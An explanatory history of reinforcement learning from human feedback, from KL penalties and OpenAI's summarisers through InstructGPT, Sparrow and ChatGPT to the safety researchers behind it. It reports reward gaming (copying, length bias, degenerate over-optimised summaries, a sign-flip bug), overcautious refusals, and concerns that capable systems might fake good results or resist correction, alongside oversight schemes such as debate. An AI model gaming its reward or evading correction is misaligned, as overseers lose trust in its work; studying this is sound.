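Here r is the reward model's score and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy makes a text eight times as probable as it was originally, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.21. Averaged over the policy's own texts, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from research on music and dialogue. In the dialogue research, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on a fixed batch of conversations, inferring people's preferences from what they wrote instead of asking them for comparisons (*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, 2019).

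The best policy under this penalty has a simple form. For a given prompt, define a new distribution

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β · log Z

Substituting this for r in the formula for R cancels ρ, and the average value of R becomes

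β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The average is therefore highest when π equals π*, which gives each text its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, which the original model gives equally often, and that their rewards are 1 and 0. The better answer ends up exp(1/β) times as probable as the other:

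| β | Ratio | Share of the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

A large β keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the original model's. With a small β, the policy can pick the highest-scoring answer almost every time, even if the reward model scored it only slightly above the others or ranked it first by mistake.

The same formula shows that the penalty is good at preventing nonsense but much weaker against fluent text that the reward model overrates. A text that was originally a million times less probable than an ordinary one needs a reward that is higher by β · log(1,000,000), or 1.4 when β = 0.1, to become equally probable. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward so that scores for the original model's texts had a standard deviation of 1, so a moderate error in the reward model could make up that difference. Gibberish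 is much less probable. If each of 24 words is a thousand times less probable than an ordinary word would be, the text needs a reward that is higher by 16.6.

On the book tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only tone or description and the penalty kept the story coherent and on topic.

### A summariser that copied

For the summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 comparisons and kept collecting them during training. Labellers preferred the resulting Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, and the news summaries 84 percent. These numbers looked suspiciously high, and the researchers called them worrisome.

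The model had learned to copy. On Reddit posts, 71 percent of the sentences in its summaries came straight from the original, and on news articles 98 percent did. It copied selectively, repeating a post's first three words 28 percent of the time but hardly ever when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". Still, labellers slightly preferred summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of every text.

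Copying had one real advantage. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the original did not support:

| Training | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Example summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Example summaries, then comparisons | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Comparisons only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

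Models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged separate facts. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, so copying was the easiest way for the model to get a high reward.

Labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were taking a shortcut, since checking whether a sentence appears in the original is quick, while checking whether a paraphrase is true takes careful reading. When picking the best of four texts, two researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The reward model had fitted the labellers' judgments well, but those judgments were not the ones the researchers wanted.

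Collecting comparisons during training made this harder to notice. Labellers had to answer quickly so that training could continue, and by the time a quality check identified a careless worker, the reward model had often already learned from that person's answers. Still, labellers preferred this version's summaries about two thirds of the time to those from a version that used only comparisons of the original model's text. The researchers concluded that they should collect comparisons in large batches and check each batch before the next round of training.

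### The flipped sign

During the same project, a programming change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the texts that labellers liked least. Reversing the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language.

The instructions for the positive-tone task told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. Because the sign of the reward was reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. Labellers kept giving these texts low ratings, which made the reward model better at recognising what to avoid and so trained the policy to write more of it. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. They suggested letting labellers halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can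 stop production by pulling a cord.

### Better labels and larger models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was OpenAI's next attempt. It used models in the style of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI trained them to summarize only Reddit posts, where copying the opening sentences makes a poor summary. The policy started from a model already trained on example summaries.

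The researchers put most of their effort into the labelling. They first made many comparisons themselves and wrote detailed instructions. They paid labellers by the hour, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the worst performers. Before reading the post, a labeller had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The labellers then compared summaries two at a time, in large batches, and rated their confidence in each judgement.

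In a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, so the disagreement came mostly from the difficulty of the task. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) says that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences in OpenAI's language work. That seems too harsh, since both of OpenAI's papers report such agreement rates. But the translation researchers had tested how different levels of reliability affect the trained model, which OpenAI did not do in either paper.

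The final reward models were trained on about 65,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. Its summaries were longer than the users', which labellers tended to like, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred them about 65 percent of the time.

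This time the model did not learn to copy. Its summaries overlapped with the posts slightly less than those of the same-sized model trained on examples. It also wrote decent summaries of news articles, although it had never trained on any. Labellers gave these an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for a model trained on news summaries and 5.54 for the human-written ones. But the first three sentences of each article scored 6.23, so news was still a poor test of summarising.

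*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports a close reproduction of the Reddit result with several sizes of Pythia, another family of language models. But "better than human" is a modest claim here, because the human summaries came from people posting on Reddit and not from skilled writers. The experiment also doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than examples, because labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have them spend as long writing excellent summaries for a rival model to imitate. Computing was expensive too, since training the larger policy took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

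### How much optimisation is too much

In the new system, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained, much like the frozen models on Atari. To measure the possible effects, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies on an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively smaller KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

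At first the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. As the policies moved further from the original model, predicted quality kept rising, but labellers' preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell.

The paper includes samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies. For a post by someone who wanted to take up gymnastics, it wrote: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of quite different posts also described someone as stubborn, continued with a row of question marks, and ended with swearing and a misspelt plea for help. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about. The reward model had been trained on ordinary summaries, and nobody had compared a summary like these with a normal one.

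Even the final reward models had a milder bias, toward longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 63 percent of the time. Training a policy on such a model can push it to write longer summaries than people want.

Over-optimisation can occur without reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N raises the score without training the policy. At the same average score, labellers found these summaries about as good as those from PPO. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to compare rewards, with N as high as 2,048. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with a reward model learned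 from comparisons.

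## How did the method reach InstructGPT and ChatGPT?

OpenAI's summariser did only one task, while GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in 2020, could attempt almost any task that involved writing. Developers sent it text through an API (an interface that lets one program use another over the internet) and received a continuation of that text. Getting GPT-3 to do the intended task took some skill.

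GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so it could continue a request instead of carrying it out. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, gives the example of asking it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give similar examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece with three more story requests, and to a question about the purpose of a list in a short program with four multiple-choice options. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time.

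Developers could get better results from GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which shows the model several finished examples before the real task. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 to follow plain instructions without such examples.

### Collecting instructions

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote and judged answers for InstructGPT. They had done well on a screening test of how they handled sensitive text and how often they agreed with the researchers.

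The project also needed realistic instructions, but people seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions because it handled them badly. The labellers therefore wrote the first ones themselves, along with example answers. OpenAI trained an early model on these examples, released it in January 2021 and collected the prompts customers typed into the Playground, its web page for trying out models. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each user and removed personal information.

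Nearly half of these prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and another 11 percent asked for ideas. Only about 18 percent were questions or classification tasks, which are the easiest for a program to mark. Over 96 percent of the data was in English.

### From rankings to a reward model

Training had three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
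2. For 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several of the models' answers from best to worst. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the model to raise its scores. This step needed no new human judgments.

In the first step, the model got worse at predicting the wording of unseen example answers after one pass through the data. But with more passes, its answers kept getting higher scores from the reward model and higher ratings from people, so the researchers trained it for 16 passes.

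In the second step, each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking saves a lot of time because the labeller reads each answer once, but a ranking of nine answers provides less information than 36 separate questions. If A ranks above B and B above C, the comparison between A and C adds nothing new.

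When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model was trained on each answer up to eight times in one pass and overfitted, learning the particular answers instead of what made them good. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and minimising their average Bradley–Terry loss, so each prompt counted equally however many answers the labeller ranked. This also took less computation, because the model scored each answer once instead of once per pair.

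The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because a larger one needed more computation and its training could be unstable. Before the third step, the researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero.

### PPO and the pretraining mix

PPO, which OpenAI had also used to train its summarisers, changes the policy in small steps because each update relies on scores for answers the policy generated before that update.

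The researchers also kept the KL penalty, measured from the model that the first step had produced. But the trained models still did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and worried that a high tax would give developers a reason not to align their models. They therefore mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. Training now maximised

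average of R + γ · average of log π(z)

Here R is the reward after the KL penalty, z is a passage of pretraining text, and π(z) is the probability the policy assigns to it. The second term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight.

The mixture reduced the drop in performance on every test. InstructGPT even scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, but it still trailed on translation and two reading comprehension tests. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores, probably because the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that has already lost some of GPT-3's abilities. That can't be the whole explanation, since measuring the penalty from GPT-3 itself gave similar results.

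### A small model preferred to a large one

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good few-shot prompt for GPT-3, and the best one reduced that figure to 71 percent.

The test prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training, but most had been written for an earlier InstructGPT model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Reward models trained on the choices of some labellers predicted other labellers' choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for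 the labellers they were trained on.

These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT learned only the tastes of a few individuals. But both groups came from the same two hiring companies, and the labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI usually had only one person judge each prompt to save money, so the training data could not show where people disagreed.

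OpenAI also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Each model had trained on about a million examples, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Academic collections tend to contain tasks with answers that a program can mark, while customers mostly wanted help with other kinds of tasks.

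This training took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 had required 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second. For the 175-billion-parameter model, training on the labellers' answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO with the pretraining mix took 60, which together is less than 2 percent of the pretraining amount. OpenAI argues from this in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the training could not have taught the model much that was new, and that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

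### Truthfulness, toxicity and remaining mistakes

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on most measures, but the results on harmful text depended heavily on the instruction:

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
| --- | --- |
| Inventing facts when working from a supplied text | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | About twice as many |
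| Toxic text, when told to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text, with no such instruction | About the same |
| Toxic text, when told to be toxic | Much more |
| Social bias | No improvement |

Size mattered for truthfulness. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size on the questions about misconceptions.

The toxicity results make sense for a model trained to follow instructions. The researchers asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. They left it to later work to determine when a model should refuse.

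Some of InstructGPT's mistakes came from the labelling. The model tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The instructions had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories. Few training prompts contained a false premise, so the reward model had few comparisons from which to learn that such answers are bad.

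### A browser, an assistant and a list of rules

InstructGPT's labellers could not easily check facts. A few months earlier, another OpenAI team had tried to make this easier by training GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser and to quote the pages it relied on. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons of answers. People preferred the best model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, which imitation alone would not be expected to achieve. The model used best-of-N sampling, with 64 answers to each question, instead of reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of a model trained only by imitation 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a model trained with PPO. Combining PPO with best-of-64 sampling gave no significant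 benefit. Sampling helps here because each attempt can visit different web pages, but it requires generating 64 times as much text for every question.

In April 2022, Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, described its own assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. In some conversations, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Reward models trained on both did well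 on both, and the conflict shrank as the models grew. The alignment tax also depended on size. Small models did worse on standard tests after training, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before with no examples in the prompt, and as well as before with a few.

For about five weeks, the Anthropic team also retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and gave the new policy to the crowd workers, which improved both the data and the assistant. This kind of repeated updating had proved essential in the 2017 experiments but was dropped in the summarisation work. To measure over-optimisation, the team split their older comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used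 in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the policy's apparent progress came from that model's errors.

For helpfulness, the probabilities predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula closely matched how often crowd workers chose each reply. But a model can predict people's choices accurately without identifying the better answer. On a question about American presidential elections, the reward models scored a polished reply with several errors much higher than one that admitted not knowing. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowd workers to check many facts, and found that the workers often favoured replies with broken web links.

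DeepMind tried to get more specific judgments from people when training Sparrow, a chatbot for answering factual questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Some participants chose the best of several replies. Others received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it and reported whether they had succeeded. The researchers fitted one reward model to the choices and another to the reports, then trained the policy on the sum of both rewards using A2C, a simpler policy gradient algorithm than PPO. After training on preferences alone, people liked Sparrow's replies more, but it also broke more rules. With both rewards, and with hostile conversations included in training, people still preferred it to the original model, and when they tried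 to make it break a rule, it did so in 8 percent of conversations. When it quoted web pages as evidence, people judged its answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time.

Before showing a reply, Sparrow produced eight candidates, four of them based on web searches, and ranked them with the formula

(probability of beating an average reply) × (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_n)^(1/n)

The first factor comes from the preference scores, in Bradley–Terry form, and each p is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The nth root leaves each rule with little effect on the total. Suppose a reply scores 1 above average and certainly follows 22 of 23 rules, but has only a 10 percent chance of following the last one. Its total is 0.73 × 0.90, or 0.66. An average reply that certainly follows every rule gets 0.5, so Sparrow would show the reply that probably breaks a rule. In tests,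 training did not reduce violations of several rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest two other reasons. They had collected less data on these rules to protect the participants' wellbeing, and web searches often turned up material that seemed to support a bad answer.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but slightly different data. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year.

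Human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue, combined it with these conversations and fine-tuned the model on both. To train the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives for a trainer to rank. It then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

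In the announcement, OpenAI did not give the number of trainers, conversations or comparisons, or the size of the model, but it did describe some of ChatGPT's faults. ChatGPT was often wordy, which OpenAI attributed partly to over-optimisation and partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. It also wrote plausible but false statements. There was no way to check whether an answer was true during reinforcement learning, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.

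Learning from demonstrations has a similar weakness. The ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, but trainers write answers from their own knowledge. If a trainer includes a fact that the model never learned, the model may learn to make up facts. It may also learn to withhold facts if a trainer admits not knowing something that the model did learn.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. Before the launch, it pitched the chatbot as an incremental update to InstructGPT, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the creation of ChatGPT, according to Patel's *John Schulman* (2024). He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried it beforehand and liked it, but nobody had raved about it. His colleagues weren't very excited either, because they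 had already finished training the much stronger GPT-4. By some estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

### How much did RLHF contribute?

ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in its underlying model, training data, training method and interface, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The InstructGPT experiments provide better evidence because the researchers could compare versions of the same model. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. That is a clear gain, but training on demonstrations had already produced a large improvement over GPT-3.

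On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, and called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. A footnote in the announcement says that the models on the API used a "similar but slightly different" training method from the one in the paper. Few readers seem to have noticed. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its writer had blamed RLHF for the odd behaviour of one of these models, text-davinci-002, and had discussed it with dozens of people over months without anyone objecting to that explanation.

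OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The ratings therefore determined which model-written answers it learned to imitate. OpenAI did not train it against a reward model, and poor answers were left out of the training data instead of being made less probable. Leike said that the top-rated answers came from a mixture of earlier trained models, but did not specify how OpenAI had trained those. If RLHF had shaped some of them, text-davinci-002 could have acquired its effects by imitating their answers.

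The next version, text-davinci-003, did use PPO against a reward model. OpenAI released it on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two versions on several tasks:

| Task | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting 250 restaurant and shop reviews by tone, with four examples | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
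| The same, with no examples | Much worse | About as good as 002 with examples |
| Writing a one-sentence summary | 23 words on average | 42 words on average |
| Writing a rhyming poem | Mostly failed to rhyme | Rhymed |

The newer model was much better at following instructions given without examples, but no better at tasks that examples had already made clear. This fits OpenAI's view that the training mainly brings out existing abilities. The longer summaries usually contained useful information, but they also match the bias towards length that Stiennon and colleagues had found in their reward models. Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and was advertising its own testing software, so it had an interest in a good result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, since OpenAI may have changed the training data between versions.

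The interface also changed. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a web page and correct it with a follow-up message, whereas the API was aimed mainly at developers. Leike later said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. But he also thought it did more of what people wanted, so his account is consistent with both of the disputed explanations for its success.

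Human comparisons have since become one source of reward among several. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model, guided by written principles, to judge which answers were less harmful. For mathematics and programming, developers often need neither kind of judgment, because a program can check the final answer or run the code. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such automatic checks to train the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025, and added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in a later stage. Comparisons are still needed for qualities that no program can verify, such as the tone of a reply, but a language model can now make many of them instead of a person.

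## Which teams kept the work going, and did it depend on them?

Most of the people who took the method from simulated robots to ChatGPT worked on safety teams, whose stated aim within AI laboratories is to prevent harm from advanced AI. They expected machines to make more and more of the world's important decisions, and wanted a way to train them to do what people want. Safety researchers have since argued about whether this work did harm by speeding up AI. The answer depends partly on whether anybody else would have done it.

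### Training by human evaluation

Paul Christiano began writing about the idea in 2015, as a PhD student at Berkeley. At the time, some safety researchers were trying to specify human values formally, or to define mathematically what it means for a machine to have little impact on its surroundings. Christiano thought it would be simpler to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to choose highly rated actions.

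One of his early posts, *Efficient feedback*, published on the explanatory essay website Arbital, uses the example of a program that answers questions. Developers usually train such a program on answers written by people. This gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one, and it pushes the program to answer as a person would, even when mechanical language would be clearer or when the program should respond "I don't know" about something obvious to any person.

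People could rate the program's own answers instead, but those answers change as the program learns, so people would have to keep rating new ones. Christiano suggested training an evaluator, in effect a reward model, alongside the program to predict the ratings. He considered the idea straightforward but suspected it would be hard to make it work. He also thought comparisons might hold up better than scores as the program improved, and the experience of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers later supported this.

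He also had a practical motive, because the cost of human feedback was already preventing safety experiments. For example, he knew of nobody who had trained a program to explain its own decisions by having people judge the explanations.

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* sets out a fuller scheme, which Christiano said corresponded to code "we could literally write today":

1. A learning program, A, proposes an action. In 99 cases out of 100, the system simply takes it.
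2. In the remaining case, a second program, B, decides whether to challenge the proposal.
3. If B challenges it, a human operator looks for faults in the proposal, with help from AI assistants that work in the same way.
4. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge.

A learns only from the actions that the operator reviews, so training pushes it to choose every action as if the operator will review it. The scheme works only if A can explain its proposals well enough for the operator and the assistants to tell good from bad, and A can't manipulate the operator. Christiano expected it to perform worse than the best existing systems in most areas.

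*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues including Christiano and John Schulman, brought the idea to a wider audience of machine learning researchers. They chose to write about accidents rather than speculate about superintelligent machines, and used the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its real goal might be to make the user happy after a few hours of careful inspection, but nobody can inspect every training run for hours. The robot has to learn mostly from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can pass that check by covering the dirt up. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight.

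"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described a version of reinforcement learning, taken largely from one of Christiano's essays, in which the agent sees its true reward only a small fraction of the time. One solution was to train a model to predict the reward and use its estimates the rest of the time. The paper suggested testing this first on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, with the reward given in a random 10 percent of runs, then on Atari games, and then on tasks with more complex rewards. If the learning was efficient enough, a person could supply the reward directly, and the paper named robot locomotion as a natural candidate for this. The 2017 experiments followed much of this plan but used comparisons instead of numerical rewards.

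### A first step towards harder problems

People can't reliably judge work they don't understand, so many safety researchers, including Christiano, expected plain RLHF to fail with systems much more capable than the people overseeing them. Such a system might learn to produce results that only look good, or behave well until it could resist correction. These researchers mainly wanted RLHF as a foundation for methods in which AI systems help people judge such work.

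Christiano's own proposal was iterated amplification, which he explained in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A person trains the AI unaided while it is weak and, as it improves, uses several copies of it as assistants to help train it further. The hope is that a person with assistants always stays ahead of the system they are training. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which made the better case.

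The most detailed plan built on reward models came from DeepMind. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that do what a user intends. They argued that keeping the reward model separate from the policy lets developers switch to a better learning algorithm without asking people to teach the goal again.

The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from their feedback, and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a bare "yes" may be as hard as working out the answer. If the system also has to explain its answer, the second assumption usually holds again, because checking an explanation tends to be easier than finding one.

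They proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks that are too hard for an unaided person to evaluate. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel, but reading a whole novel for every judgment would take too long. The developer first trains simpler agents, also from human feedback, to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. A person then uses these agents' reports to judge the novels. Once trained, the writing agent could in turn help to evaluate something harder.

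They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which Irving and his co-authors had introduced for debate. Let x be a proposed piece of behaviour and φ(x) the statement that a person, on checking it, finds it good. Ordinary reward modelling then resembles a problem of the form

∃x φ(x)

or "there is an x that passes the check". An example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. It may take an enormous search to find such a trip, but anyone can check one quickly. With an assistant, the problem becomes

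∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x that passes the check whatever the response y". The assistant looks for the most damaging response, and the person only has to judge x and y together. Every further level of assistance adds another "there is" or "for all", and almost any statement that interests mathematicians needs only a finite number of them. But the analogy assumes that the assistant finds the right response and that the person makes no mistake in the final check. Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors at one level would grow at the next.

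These plans explain why safety researchers wanted to get RLHF working first. Recursive reward modelling uses it at every level. In debate, the person's verdict is the reward, so training needs a reward model to predict the verdicts people don't have time to give. The argument is weaker for amplification, which in its original form trains the system to imitate the answers of a person with assistants. That requires time-consuming human input, but not necessarily comparisons.

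Other reasons were less technical. RLHF gave researchers a realistic baseline to improve on and moved laboratories away from rewards that a program could compute, such as winning a game. Christiano also thought he could hardly persuade colleagues to work on RLHF's failures when nobody had built it or seen it fail, especially since most of the people he spoke to before 2017 considered it impractical.

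Christiano had expected the next steps, debate and similar methods, to start giving interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he later estimated that they needed models about a hundred times larger. He considers this delay the best argument that the early work had little impact, since safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that work with smaller models.

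### The people and their teams

Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered having a program make the comparisons, which would have been enough to show that a system could learn from a practical number of them. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. The published experiments included both human and program-generated comparisons. In its June 2017 announcement, OpenAI presented the work as a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team and invited people interested in such problems to join its own team. The two organisations planned to keep working together on long-term safety, and researchers from both wrote the 2018 paper that added demonstrations to the Atari experiments.

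Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he had planned. Much of the progress came from Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate. Christiano says Irving was more convinced than he was that language was the right place to study RLHF. In 2018, Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own software while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. Its first RLHF project was the 2019 work on story continuations and summaries.

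Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. After the team's second summarisation project, in 2020, he thought the method was nearly ready for use in products. Some members began applying it to products under Ryan Lowe and eventually became a separate team, which built InstructGPT. Others studied tasks that people can judge only with help from AI. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, succeeded him.

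Amodei also left OpenAI around then and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including Tom Brown, who had worked on both the 2017 experiments and the 2019 language models. Anthropic's 2022 assistant therefore drew directly on experience gained at OpenAI.

Schulman came to ChatGPT by a different route, as a specialist in reinforcement learning. He told Patel that GPT-2 had impressed him but had not fully convinced him that language models would change everything, and he and his team turned to them only after GPT-3. While working on WebGPT, they noticed that people who ask questions naturally want to ask follow-up questions, so they decided to make the next version conversational. For much of 2022 the chat model was a side project. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was the instruction-following work, and when the first versions of GPT-4 trained to follow instructions proved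 very good, people "forgot about chat for a little while".

The researchers later merged the two branches by combining the instruction data with the chat data. Schulman thinks the chat format made labelling easier. Labellers found it hard to say what it meant to continue a text helpfully, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. As a result, the model had a more coherent personality.

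Other accounts agree with Christiano's on the main points. The AI safety podcast AXRP introduces him as someone who came to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and Schulman describes his own team the same way Christiano does. But the accounts of Amodei's advice and Irving's plans come only from Christiano.

### Researchers outside the laboratories

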